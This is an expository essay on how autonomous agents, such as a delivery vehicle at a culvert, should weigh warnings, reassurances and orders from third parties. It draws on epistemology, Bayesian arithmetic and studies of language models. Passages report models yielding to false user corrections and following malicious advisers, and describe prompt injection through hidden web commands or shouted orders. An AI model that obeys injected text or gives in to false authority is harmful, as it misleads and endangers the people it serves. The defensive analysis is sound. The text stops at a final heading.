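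Other reductionists ask only for evidence about this speaker on this occasion. A common counterexample is a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. The traveller knows almost nothing about the stranger but seems justified in believing the answer. The philosopher Kenyon replies that the traveller can still draw on the context.

The main objection to default trust is that it permits gullibility. A reader may have no reason to doubt an anonymous blogger, yet it seems irresponsible to believe the blogger for that reason alone. On some hybrid views, the hearer needs only weak reasons, provided the speaker really is reliable. These views may explain well when a belief is justified, but an agent cannot use them to decide whom to believe, because it does not know whether the speaker is reliable.

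Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, leaves this dispute open, because evidence about a speaker can outweigh any default. For example, if you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, you might reasonably believe them until you open your eyes and see that they are wearing a blindfold.

An agent on site can usually see something of this kind. The vehicle can see the farmer working in the next field, with a tractor that probably uses the track. The choice of default matters more for sources such as an unsigned comment in a configuration file, which anyone could have written.

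### Bayes' rule at the culvert

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in the vehicle's estimate. If p is the risk before the vehicle hears anything, h the informant's hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

risk after a warning = ph ÷ [ph + (1 − p)f]

risk after a reassurance = p(1 − h) ÷ [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose the farmer has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Of 1,000 culverts with a 2% risk, 20 will fail, and the farmer warns about 18 of them. The other 980 will hold, but the farmer warns about 196 of those. Only 18 of the 214 warnings are correct, so a warning raises the estimated risk to 18 ÷ 214, or 8.4%. Two of the 786 reassurances are wrong, so a reassurance lowers the estimate to 0.25%.

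| What the vehicle hears | Risk of failure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| One warning | 8.4% |
| Two independent warnings | 29% |
| One reassurance | 0.25% |
| One reassurance, then a neighbour repeating it | 0.25% |
| Two independent reassurances | 0.03% |

Although this farmer is a good informant, more than nine in ten of their warnings are false because the hazard, like landmines, is rare.

These errors also reduce the value of asking. If the vehicle crosses after a reassurance and goes round after a warning, it loses an average of 2 units from failures and 2.1 from detours. Without an answer it would lose 10, so asking is worth about 5.9 units, compared with 9.8 if the informant were perfect. That is still well above the 2 units the vehicle loses by asking.

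The neighbour who repeats the farmer's reassurance leaves the risk at 0.25%. Goldman proves that such agreement adds evidence only if the neighbour is more likely to agree with the farmer when the farmer is right than when the farmer is wrong. A guru's followers agree with the guru either way, so a thousand of them are no better as evidence than the guru alone. A neighbour who repeats only 40% of what the farmer says also adds no evidence if they repeat 40% of the truths and 40% of the mistakes.

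Real informants are often partly independent. Suppose the neighbour has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the farmer, but repeats the farmer's answer half the time and judges the edge for themselves the other half. If the farmer gives a reassurance, the neighbour also reassures 90% of the time when the culvert is sound and 55% of the time when it is not. The neighbour's reassurance therefore lowers the risk from 0.25% to 0.16%, whereas one from a fully independent neighbour would lower it to 0.03%.

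People can also share a mistake without speaking to each other. If the farmer and the neighbour both last crossed in August, neither has seen what October's rain did. Goldman writes that a second opinion can add something if the second person has their own source, as another eyewitness does, or has heard the first person's reasons and tested them critically. The vehicle can ask the neighbour how they know and when they last looked.

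### Choosing between informants who disagree

Suppose the farmer says the edge gives way and the operator says by phone that it is sound. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

A layperson often cannot check experts' arguments but can notice how the experts answer each other. The operator may say a crew packed stone along the edge in May, and the farmer may reply that the stone washed out in October. If the operator has no answer, the vehicle has some evidence that the farmer knows more, even though it cannot judge stonework itself. Goldman warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly people reply, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

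Agreement from other people counts only to the extent that those people are reliable and independent, so a small group can outweigh a larger one. Credentials are also a form of agreement, since they show that established experts have approved someone's training.

Interests can distort even sincere opinions. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An operator who would have to pay for repairs has a reason to call the edge sound. The farmer may want fewer vehicles on the track.

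A statement against the speaker's interest can deserve extra weight. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that what a speaker stands to lose by making a claim is relevant evidence when nobody can check the claim directly. A farmer who reports a weak culvert that they may have to pay for probably has good reason to believe it is weak. Loi adds that the potential loss must be real, because people also admit small weaknesses to seem honest.

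Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of reliability. Laypeople can check them without expert knowledge when a claim that only experts can assess today becomes easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Similarly, the farmer may be the only person who can tell tonight that the edge is about to give way, but anyone can check by looking for the hole in the morning.

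All five tests assess the speaker. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* criticises the approach of Goldman and his successors but agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling the issue themselves against trained experts. The vehicle is better placed than most laypeople here, because its camera may show whether there is any stone along the edge.

### Experience without credentials

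A farmer who meets the vehicle for the first time has no track record with it and probably no qualification in culverts. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, argue that such people can still be experts. They reject "lay expertise" as a contradiction and use the term experience-based experts for people who have specialist skills without certificates. These experts form small groups rather than being spread evenly through the public. One such group was the Cumbrian sheep farmers, who in some respects knew more than the ministry's scientists about sheep on contaminated hills.

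Experience alone does not make someone an expert. Collins and Evans point out that a person can spend many mornings lying in bed without becoming an expert at it, because anyone can do it without practice. Astrology does take practice, but they exclude it from technical decisions because of its content. They admit they have little to say about how to decide which skills to exclude for that reason.

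They also distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss it intelligently with those who do. Two groups can combine what they know even if only one has interactional expertise in the other's field. In Cumbria, the scientists could have learned enough about hill farming to use the farmers' advice, without the farmers having to learn radiation science. The agent should likewise do the translating. If the farmer says the bank is "rotten", the agent should find out what that means for a two-tonne load.

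According to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on the pair's 2007 book, each sign of expertise leaves some people out. Requiring credentials excludes experts who have none, and requiring a track record excludes people who are new to the public debate, as the sheep farmers were. In the notes, experience is the best criterion, though it doesn't guarantee competence.

An agent that meets the same engineers every week can rely on track records, as Goldman prefers, by noting how often each one turns out to be right. With a stranger, it can assess experience instead by asking how often they use the track, what they drive, and whether they have crossed it in weather like today's.

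### What familiarity hides

Long experience can also make an informant less likely to mention a hazard. People leave out habits they take for granted, and they also get used to dangers they cannot remove. A technician who works beside a leaking valve every day may sincerely say that the plant is fine, meaning that it is no worse than usual. The technician is competent and honest by ordinary standards, but an agent that relied on them to report valve faults would miss many.

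A history without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Someone may say, "I've crossed after rain fifty times and never had trouble." If the risk is 2% each time, the chance of fifty safe crossings in a row is still 36% (0.98⁵⁰). Fifty safe crossings are compatible with a risk of almost 6%, even if they were all made in the same conditions and the same kind of vehicle. The vehicle should therefore judge the risk by the number of crossings, not by how certain the person feels.

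Safety researchers typically test how well construction workers notice hazards by showing them photographs of a site or taking them to a work area, asking them to name the hazards, and comparing the answers with a list prepared by safety specialists. Workers often miss a substantial share of the hazards, including some in work they do regularly. This method measures the hit rate, but it doesn't measure false alarms unless the researchers also count the harmless things that workers called dangerous. The specialists' list is itself a record, so it may leave out a hazard that only the workers know about.

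A newcomer sometimes notices what residents have stopped seeing. Rachael Knudsen, the AJC videographer in Atlanta, did not need to know the road to see which lane had less water. If the vehicle can easily ask two people, a resident and a recent arrival may be more useful than two residents, because they are less likely to overlook the same things.

### Prejudice as a source of error

A listener can also go wrong by doubting a good informant. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credit. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth.

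Fricker's main concern is the wrong done to the speaker when the hearer fails to respect them as someone who knows things. The hearer also loses information, which can cause an accident in a hazardous place. Suppose the vehicle puts the risk at 0.5% and would normally cross. A farmer with a 90% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate then gives a warning, which should raise the vehicle's estimate to 2.2% and make it take the detour. But because of the farmer's accent, the vehicle assumes a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. It estimates the risk at 0.6% and crosses, with an expected loss of 22 units, compared with 10 for the detour.

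Language models can show similar source effects. Loi describes an experiment in which models rated the strength of short policy arguments from 0 to 1, with the same text attributed to different organisations. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. A civil-rights argument scored about the same for both groups (0.72 and 0.74), so the model had no fixed preference for one of them. The national-security argument may have scored lower for CODEPINK because it was unexpected from that group. In an earlier study that Loi cites, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to zero when researchers attributed the statement to "a person from China".

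Loi allows models to consider who is speaking, since the speaker's position is part of the evidence when nobody can verify a claim. But Loi wants models to judge an argument's logic separately, so that doubts about whether a source would really say something do not lower the score for logic.

For the vehicle, this means considering facts about the farmer that are relevant to the edge, such as having worked beside it all week, and ignoring the farmer's accent, age and clothes. A deployer can test for prejudice by giving the agent the same warning from speakers who differ only in accent, age or clothes. If the agent's estimate of the risk changes, these irrelevant details are affecting it.

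### Robots that learn whom to believe

Roboticists have built systems that estimate people's accuracy from experience. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) describes a robot that loses track of its position in an office building and can ask people at their desks where it is. The robot estimates how often each person answers and what share of their answers are right. It occasionally acts at random to learn more, and recalculates its plan only when someone's record differs significantly from its estimate.

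Rosenthal and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a robot and two helpers. The robot gained 10 points for reaching the right place, lost 10 for reaching the wrong one, and lost 1 for each question a helper answered. One helper was available 70% of the time and the other 40%. After 5,000 runs, the robot estimated their availability at 67% and 41%. When it also had to learn how accurate the helpers were, it learned faster about the one it visited more often.

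Nobody tells this robot whether an answer was correct, so it scores each answer against its own belief about where it is. If that belief is wrong, it may rate an accurate helper as unreliable. The method works best when the robot has good evidence of its own and least needs help. A vehicle that scored farmers against its map would mark down any farmer who reported a hazard missing from the map.

The robot can average two readings from a noisy sensor, but Rosenthal and colleagues also assume that asking the same person again produces the same answer. If the farmer says "it's fine" three times, the vehicle still has only one piece of evidence.

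A single accuracy score does not distinguish a liar from someone who is guessing. This matters because a person who means to mislead can be accurate about small things and then lie about a large one. In *Would a Robot Trust You?*, Vinanzi and colleagues (2019) tried to represent the difference by giving a humanoid robot a model of other people's beliefs and intentions and a memory of past encounters, so that it could estimate how far to trust each person. On a task that psychologists had designed for children, the robot got the same results as the children.

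### How language models respond to correction

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested whether seven language models could tell a user who was right from one who was wrong. For each model, they collected up to 150 questions it consistently answered correctly and up to 150 it consistently answered incorrectly. A simulated user then urged the model to change its answer, without giving reasons. The user was wrong about the first set and right about the second. The user simply disagreed, claimed authority, repeated the objection, or cited a textbook that the model could not look up.

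A good listener accepts corrections and rejects false claims. Basta and colleagues measure the difference as

d′ = z(share of corrections accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted),

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A model that accepts 75% of corrections and 10% of false claims scores 0.67 + 1.28, or about 2. A model that accepts both equally often scores zero, whether it always gives in or never does. On the same scale, the farmer with a 90% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate scores 2.1.

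The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave in to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 gave in at least 96% of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more willing to give in and made four worse at telling whether the user was right. More forceful wording mostly had little effect, and it backfired with the GPT-6 models.

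Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only if the reasons for changing it still held up when reconsidered. With this instruction, Llama accepted 11% of false claims from a user who claimed authority, down from 97%, but its acceptance of correct claims also fell, from 99% to 38%. An agent with a similar instruction might therefore ignore most farmers even when they are right, though it would probably resist most liars.

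The models did better in a second experiment, which gave them a fact to check. Acting as customer-support agents, they were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five models never made the change without confirmation in 960 conversations each, although some of them had readily abandoned correct answers in the first experiment. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and the user had claimed authority in 45 of those 58. At the culvert, no system message can confirm that the farmer is right, but a deployer can still set checkable conditions, such as that the informant has seen the edge since the rain began.

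### How far a track record extends

The users in *Correction or Manipulation?* had no track record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a complete record for each informant. Two residents of a fictional river village forecast the river level each week, and a 20-week log showed that one had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models then rated the probability of various claims from 0 to 100, given which resident supported each one.

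All six models gave new river forecasts more credence when they came from the better forecaster, with differences ranging from 15.5 to 41.1 points. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, taking the records at face value would give a difference of 40 points (90% against 50%). Twenty weeks is a short record, so a somewhat smaller difference is reasonable. But the differences for GPT-5 (19.3 points) and Llama 3.3 (15.5 points) suggest that these models gave the evidence too little weight.

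Guan also asked about the causes of events in the village, such as whether a summer fever came from goat pens. Five models still favoured the better forecaster, by 18 to 30 points, while Llama hardly did. When the proposed cause was a spirit, the difference was under 6 points in every model. It is sensible to limit this preference, because skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowing what causes fevers, but it is less clear that 18 to 30 points is the right amount when the proposed cause is goat pens.

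The forecaster's explanation of the record also mattered. The better forecaster's advantage on natural causes fell by about 5 to 18 points when that forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, although the log was the same. Crediting an "intuitive sense" of the river had a similar effect in some models. With Qwen3.5, the advantage was 26 points when the forecaster credited the post and 11.4 when the forecaster credited intuition.

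An experienced operator with tacit knowledge may be right 18 times out of 20, yet the agent may trust them less because they can only say "I just know." When there is a good record of an informant's accuracy, the agent should give it more weight than the informant's explanation of how they know.

### Agents that follow advice they rate as bad

A model may recognize bad advice and still act on it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites with viruses, picking the best offer from online listings that included a scam, and choosing the code change that would fix a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, acted as an adviser that knew the right answer and was secretly either helpful or malicious.

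Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks on average. They solved 91% with a helpful adviser and about 31% with a malicious one. There were only 24 tasks, four of them on the web, so the results for individual models are imprecise, but the overall drop with a malicious adviser is far too large to be chance.

Robinson and colleagues then asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (directly against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. The agents could evidently tell the two apart when asked, but often did not use that ability when choosing what to do.

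The proposed remedy, a "vigilance harness", requires this evaluation. One query is used to extract the action the adviser recommends, a second to rate that action without seeing the adviser's message, and a third to choose an action as if there were no adviser. Ordinary code then updates a trust score, λ, which starts at 0.5. After the first piece of advice with a positive rating v, the score becomes 0.5 + 0.25v². The agent follows the adviser only if λ exceeds the agent's own estimated success rate.

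The harness raised the agents' success rate by about 36 percentage points under malicious advice, to roughly 67%, but lowered it by about 17 points under helpful advice, to roughly 74%. Both rates are close to the 71% the agents achieved alone. On these averages, the harness protects agents mainly by making them behave as if they had no adviser. A one-sentence warning that the advice might be manipulative lowered success under helpful advice by a similar amount and gave only half the protection against malicious advice.

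Under this formula, a farmer would have trouble getting the agent to follow their advice. If the agent's own success rate is 70%, it follows a first piece of advice only if the advice is rated about 0.9 or higher, and helpful advice averaged 0.54. An adviser who keeps giving good advice will eventually pass the threshold, but the vehicle meets the farmer only once, so the farmer can't build up that record.

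The harness rates advice using information the model already has, so it can catch a scam the model would detect by itself. But if the map shows an open track and the farmer says "go round", the model may rate the advice poorly, and the farmer's trust score will then fall because the farmer has information the model lacks. Goldman rules out this way of judging experts for laypeople, who have no reliable opinions on the subject to compare with the experts' opinions.

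### A stranger met once

The farmer's 90% and 20% are invented, and the vehicle has no history with this farmer to calculate real ones from. The deployer could instead collect rates for kinds of informant, without keeping anyone's name. It would record whether each person had seen the place themselves, how recently, and how often they used it, then compare their answers with an inspector's findings, much as mine-clearance organisations can do for their classes of source.

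Estimating a hit rate takes a lot of data because only culverts that are actually unsafe count toward it. If an inspector finds ten unsafe culverts and farmers had warned about nine of them, the estimated hit rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%.

The vehicle can also ask a question whose answer it can check. A line of leaves on the bank may show how high the water came last night, so the vehicle could first ask the farmer how high it came. Suppose people who know the spot answer correctly 95% of the time and people who are bluffing do so 30% of the time. If the vehicle starts at even odds that the farmer knows the spot, a correct answer raises the probability to 76%. The question should be closely related to the hazard, because someone who knows the water level well may know little about the edge.

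The vehicle can work out how reliable the farmer needs to be even if nobody has measured the farmer's hit rate or false-alarm rate. At a 2% risk, it will go round unless the farmer's reassurance brings the risk below the 1% break-even point. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, that requires a hit rate above about 60%. If the false-alarm rate could be anything from zero to 50%, the required hit rate ranges from 51% to 75%. The vehicle therefore needs only good reason to think that this person would notice and mention a bad edge at least four times in five, not an exact figure. A farmer who crossed with a loaded trailer this morning may meet that standard, but a walker on holiday does not.

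When prompted for a stranger's hit rate, a language model will readily give a number that may have no data behind it. It would be safer for the deployer to set cautious default rates for each kind of informant and change them only after inspections. A specific answer can still be useful when the speaker's reliability is unknown. For example, if a stranger says the downstream edge has cracked, the vehicle can point its camera there.

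## Advice as evidence and advice as instruction

The farmer might just shout "Turn round!" instead of describing the edge. A statement like "The culvert is weak" is evidence, which the vehicle can weigh against the map and the weather. "Turn round" is an instruction, and anyone who gives an instruction claims a right to direct the vehicle.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an order from a legitimate authority replaces at least some of a person's other reasons, whereas evidence is added to them. A driver who sees a police officer's raised hand should stop, rather than add the signal to an estimate of the risk ahead and then decide.

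### What an order reveals

The vehicle can learn from an order that it has no duty to obey. It should record that a person in the next field shouted "turn round", without adding "turn round" to its list of tasks. It can estimate how likely the shout would be if the culvert were about to fail, and compare that with how likely it would be if the culvert were sound.

Suppose people nearby shout at vehicles at 50% of unsafe culverts and, because they are mistaken or dislike the vehicle, at 5% of sound ones. If the vehicle initially put the chance that a culvert was unsafe at 2%, a shout raises that to about 17%. But Carolyn Marvin's protest against the delivery robot in Philadelphia was no evidence of a hazard, because she would presumably have blocked the robot even if the pavement was safe.

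### How developers treat third parties

Developers of large language models publish documents about how they want their models to behave, including whose instructions the models should follow. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, call these people "principals". They are Anthropic itself, the companies that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. (Anthropic calls the companies "operators", but they correspond to the deployer here, not to the people who run a site.)

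Claude should act on behalf of its principals and give weight to their instructions. It should also consider the interests of third parties, but it doesn't work for them. If Claude were driving a delivery vehicle, it should avoid blocking a farmer's gate, but it would have no general duty to follow the farmer's orders. When a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should likewise treat those instructions as information about the email rather than as orders.

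Third parties are still entitled to honesty. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". To calm the farmer, the vehicle could not promise to turn round and then cross anyway. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it, so a deployer should check which rules apply to its model.

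OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" of OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI wants models to follow applicable instructions from this chain even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI argues that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society.

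The farmer is outside this chain too. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warned that a third party could mislead an assistant into pursuing the wrong goal, for instance through malicious instructions hidden in a website. Under that version, instructions in web pages, files or the output of software tools had no authority by default.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries, and that instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value. This leaves room for an agent to depart from a deployer's exact words when it learns something the deployer did not know.

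Microsoft AI opened its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* to public consultation in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code centres on human control and should guide model development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For an agent on site, "human control" cannot mean control by whoever is nearest, because any passer-by could then take over a delivery vehicle by giving it orders.

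### Why agents should not obey whatever they read or hear

A language model receives its deployer's instructions as text, and it usually receives web pages, emails and transcribed speech as text too. Developers can label the source of each piece and train the model to treat it accordingly, but the model may still mistake other text for its deployer's instructions. Prompt injection attacks exploit this confusion. An attacker might hide a command in a web page, paint it on a sign or shout it at a passing vehicle that the model controls.

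Text also doesn't prove who wrote it. A message that begins "This is the depot" may come from the depot or from someone who wants the parcels. If the vehicle obeys the message and causes damage, the deployer is responsible, even though the deployer never gave the order.

Obeying strangers' orders would also encourage more strangers to give them. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they think firm rules make sense where the lack of them "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Orders from strangers fit this description, because a trick that worked on one vehicle would work on every vehicle in the fleet.

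But an agent could take this rule too far and ignore warnings phrased as orders. Suppose a script begins with the comment "DO NOT RUN: this deletes live orders", and nobody knows who wrote it. The agent doesn't have to obey the comment, but it has good reason to check what the script deletes. Developers who train agents to resist embedded commands should also test whether the agents still notice embedded warnings.

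### Stopping for the police, and staying stopped

Some people have authority over an agent they neither own nor use. A police officer directing traffic can overrule the traffic lights and the deployer's route without having to give a reason.

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall because its cars would stop when such an officer signalled but might not stay stopped. A car that then entered the junction without permission could cause a crash. 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the US regulator's notice, puts the number of cars at 4,488, which Rivers describes as Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

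The recall came after a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. The recall covers software older than the 17 September release, and Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before filing the recall.

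Neither report explains why the software let the cars move off. It may have treated the signal as evidence about the junction at that moment. If an officer's raised hand means only "the way is blocked now", that evidence weakens once the officer is out of sight and the junction looks clear, but if the gesture is an instruction, it stays in force until the officer, or someone else with authority, releases the car. An agent therefore needs to remember who stopped it and what would count as a release.

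Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. In November 2026 the regulator began examining whether Waymo's software update had worked because, according to Claims Journal, most of the violations came after Waymo installed it.

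Instructions can also come without words or hand signals. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes the rolling roadblock, in which California police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold back traffic. Hogan had never heard of this before moving to the state, but slowed down and stayed behind the police the first time. A Waymo car tried to pass one, and according to Rivers it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Local drivers know what the weaving means, but a newcomer can also work out that the police do not want anyone to overtake.

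California also gives officials ways to reach a driverless car without relying on it to read gestures. Under Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose requirements took effect in July 2026, driverless cars must have a two-way voice link so that emergency officials nearby can talk to a person at the company. Officials can also send the company an "emergency geofencing message", which requires it to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area.

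The voice link lets a human judge who is speaking and what they want, but it may be slow if many cars need attention at once, as in the San Francisco power failure. An exclusion zone applies to the whole fleet and stays in force when a car loses sight of an officer. However, the farmer cannot declare one, and someone must first tell the officials about the danger. A resident who sees a creek rising could phone the emergency services, who could then use that report to issue an order that the cars must follow.

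### When obedience is a mistake

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that a robot can sometimes serve a person better by disobeying them. Their argument has four premises:

1. The robot's purpose is to get the person what they want, which may differ from what they order.
2. The robot does not know exactly what the person wants, but the person's orders are evidence of it.
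3. The person usually orders what suits them best, but sometimes makes a mistake.
4. The robot has an accurate model of what the person might care about and how often they make mistakes.

After each order, the robot can estimate the value of every available action from all the orders so far, and choose the best. The action the person ordered is always one of the options, so

max over actions a of E[value of a | orders] ≥ E[value of the ordered action | orders].

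The robot therefore expects to do at least as well as one that always obeys. If the person never makes a mistake, both robots do equally well. But suppose a shopkeeper has sent glassware by the smooth road 19 times and then orders the rough road for the 20th load. The robot might reasonably infer that the shopkeeper misspoke, and take the smooth road or at least ask.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Milli and colleagues found that a robot's performance can suffer badly when its model omits something the person cares about, because it then mistakes sensible orders for errors. They suggest that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but lean towards obedience. They also propose a way to check the model. A robot with a sound model should obey nearly all of the first orders it receives, since it has little evidence for overruling anyone. If it disobeys from the start, its model is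 probably missing something.

The argument applies well to the deployer's order at the culvert. The deployer told the vehicle to take the track because the map shows it as open, but the deployer's aim is to get the load delivered without losing the vehicle. Once the farmer has described the edge, the vehicle serves that aim better by going round, and it should report the change.

The argument does not work in the same way for the farmer's order. The first premise fails because the vehicle is not there to get the farmer what they want. The second fails because "stop" is evidence about the ground, not about what the deployer wants. So knowing more than the deployer does not by itself give the farmer the deployer's authority.

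Still, the weakness in the fourth premise is a reason to obey the farmer. Suppose the vehicle trusts the map and puts the risk at 0.1%. A farmer with a 90% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate tells it to stop. This raises its estimate to only 0.45%, below the 1% break-even point, so it crosses. If the risk before the farmer spoke was really 2%, the correct estimate is now 8.4%, and crossing loses 84 units on average. Obeying and going round would have lost only 10.

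If the risk is 0.1%, as the vehicle estimates, crossing would lose about 4.5 units on average, so obeying wastes 5.5 units. Obeying is therefore the better policy if the true risk is 2% in more than about 7% of the cases where a farmer says stop and the vehicle estimates a 0.1% risk. A deployer that doubts its maps could let any bystander stop its vehicles. Under Raz's account, bystanders would then have a narrow authority, justified because the vehicle does better by following their order than by relying on its own estimate.

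### Four cases

When a farmer says stop, the vehicle should stop and ask why. If the farmer describes the edge, the vehicle should treat the description as evidence and take the detour. If the farmer owns the track and says "keep off my land", the state of the culvert doesn't matter, because an owner can generally refuse entry to a private track. The vehicle cannot easily check who owns the track, so it should leave and let the deployer find out whether there is a right of way.

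A stranger who says "go on" to a waiting vehicle is offering both reassurance that the track is safe and permission to use it. The permission is worthless if the stranger has no authority over the track, and the reassurance may be worth little because people often wave vehicles through out of politeness. If strangers do so at 90% of sound culverts and 70% of unsafe ones, a wave lowers the estimated risk that a culvert is unsafe from 2% to about 1.6%, and the vehicle should still go round. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light. It should wait, because a private person cannot suspend a traffic signal. In software, a comment from an unknown account that reads "safe to delete, go ahead" does not authorise a deletion.

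Someone in a high-visibility vest may be a road worker with the legal power to direct traffic, a volunteer at a village fair or a thief. Anyone can buy a vest, so the agent should judge an order by what it would make the agent do. If the person tells it to stop or keep out, it can comply first and check afterwards, since a false order to do so usually causes only a delay. Warnings need less support than reassurances for the same reason. If the person tells it to pass a red light or enter a closed lane, it should look for cones, a marked vehicle and other drivers obeying the same person, and contact its support centre if it is still unsure. It should not open its cargo hatch on the person's orders, because even a real road worker's power to direct traffic does not include a right to the parcels.

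After stopping, the vehicle should stay where it is even if the person in the vest walks behind a lorry. It also needs a way to end the wait, or a prankster could leave it there all night. After a few minutes without a signal, it could ask support centre staff to check whether the order still applies.

The hardest of the four cases is when a site foreman contradicts the deployer. Suppose the deployer has told the vehicle to unload at the east gate by noon, but the foreman says nobody may use that gate until a crane has finished lifting. The foreman is an operator with authority over movement on the site, and probably knows more about the crane. The vehicle should wait and tell the deployer that it will be late. If the deployer replies "go in anyway", the vehicle should still wait, and not look for a gap in the fence, because the deployer cannot grant access to somebody else's site. Under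 Microsoft's draft, failing to deliver would be better than working around the rule.

The foreman's authority also has limits. If the foreman tells the vehicle to use a steep haul road that the deployer has ruled out for its vehicles, the vehicle should decline and ask the deployer. In general, it should move only where both of them allow it, and either can stop it. Hogan raises a similar conflict on public roads, where police might divert a robotaxi onto a highway it is not allowed to use. Staying put could block an ambulance, so the car should pull over if it can and let an employee resolve the conflict by talking to the officer over the voice link.

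A deployer that regularly delivers to the same site can settle most of this with the site's management beforehand. They can agree who may stop the vehicle, who may release it and who may change its route, and give the foreman a code or a phone number to prove their identity. The code confirms that the foreman is entitled to give the order, but the foreman can still be wrong about the ground. If the foreman sends the vehicle over a trench cover that a labourer has just called loose, the vehicle should stop and ask them both.

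## Acting on warnings and reassurances

After hearing a warning or a reassurance, the vehicle must decide for itself whether to cross or go round, unless someone with authority has ordered it to stop.

### The action threshold

The vehicle should cross only if the chance of failure is below the break-even point of 1% (10 ÷ 1,000). More generally, an agent should take a risk only if the chance of failure is below the loss from the precaution divided by the loss from the failure. Weather forecasters call this fraction the cost-loss ratio. Stephenson (2025) combines this ratio with how common a hazard is and how often forecasters catch it to calculate the expected loss from relying on warnings.

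One answer from the farmer with a 90% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate is enough to decide, because a reassurance lowers the estimated risk to 0.25% and a warning raises it to 8.4%.

Now suppose that someone fishing below the culvert could be hurt, and the deployer puts the loss at 10,000 units. The risk threshold for crossing falls to 0.1%. One reassurance is no longer enough, because crossing at a 0.25% risk loses 25 units on average. Two independent reassurances would be enough, because they lower the risk to 0.03%. The vehicle still goes round after a single warning.

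A second opinion may not be worth the trouble, though. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives the average loss from acting on a forecaster's warnings as

(hits × C + false alarms × C + misses × L) ÷ N,

where C is the loss from the precaution, L the loss from an unprevented failure and N the number of cases. Suppose the vehicle crosses only if two independent informants both reassure it. At 1,000 culverts with a 2% risk, it can expect 19.8 hits, 352.8 false alarms and 0.2 misses, for an average loss of 5.7 units. The questions add 3.6 units, since the vehicle needs a second informant only if the first one reassures it. The total is 9.3 units, compared with 10 for always going round.

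The vehicle cannot work out from its data that an injury should count as 10,000 units. Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori (2019), in *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk*, argue that any threshold of acceptable risk is partly arbitrary because it expresses a community's values. They want whoever sets the threshold to do so openly and explain the reasoning. For a public road, this suggests that the deployer should at least publish the figure it uses for an injury.

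### Why warnings need less support than reassurances

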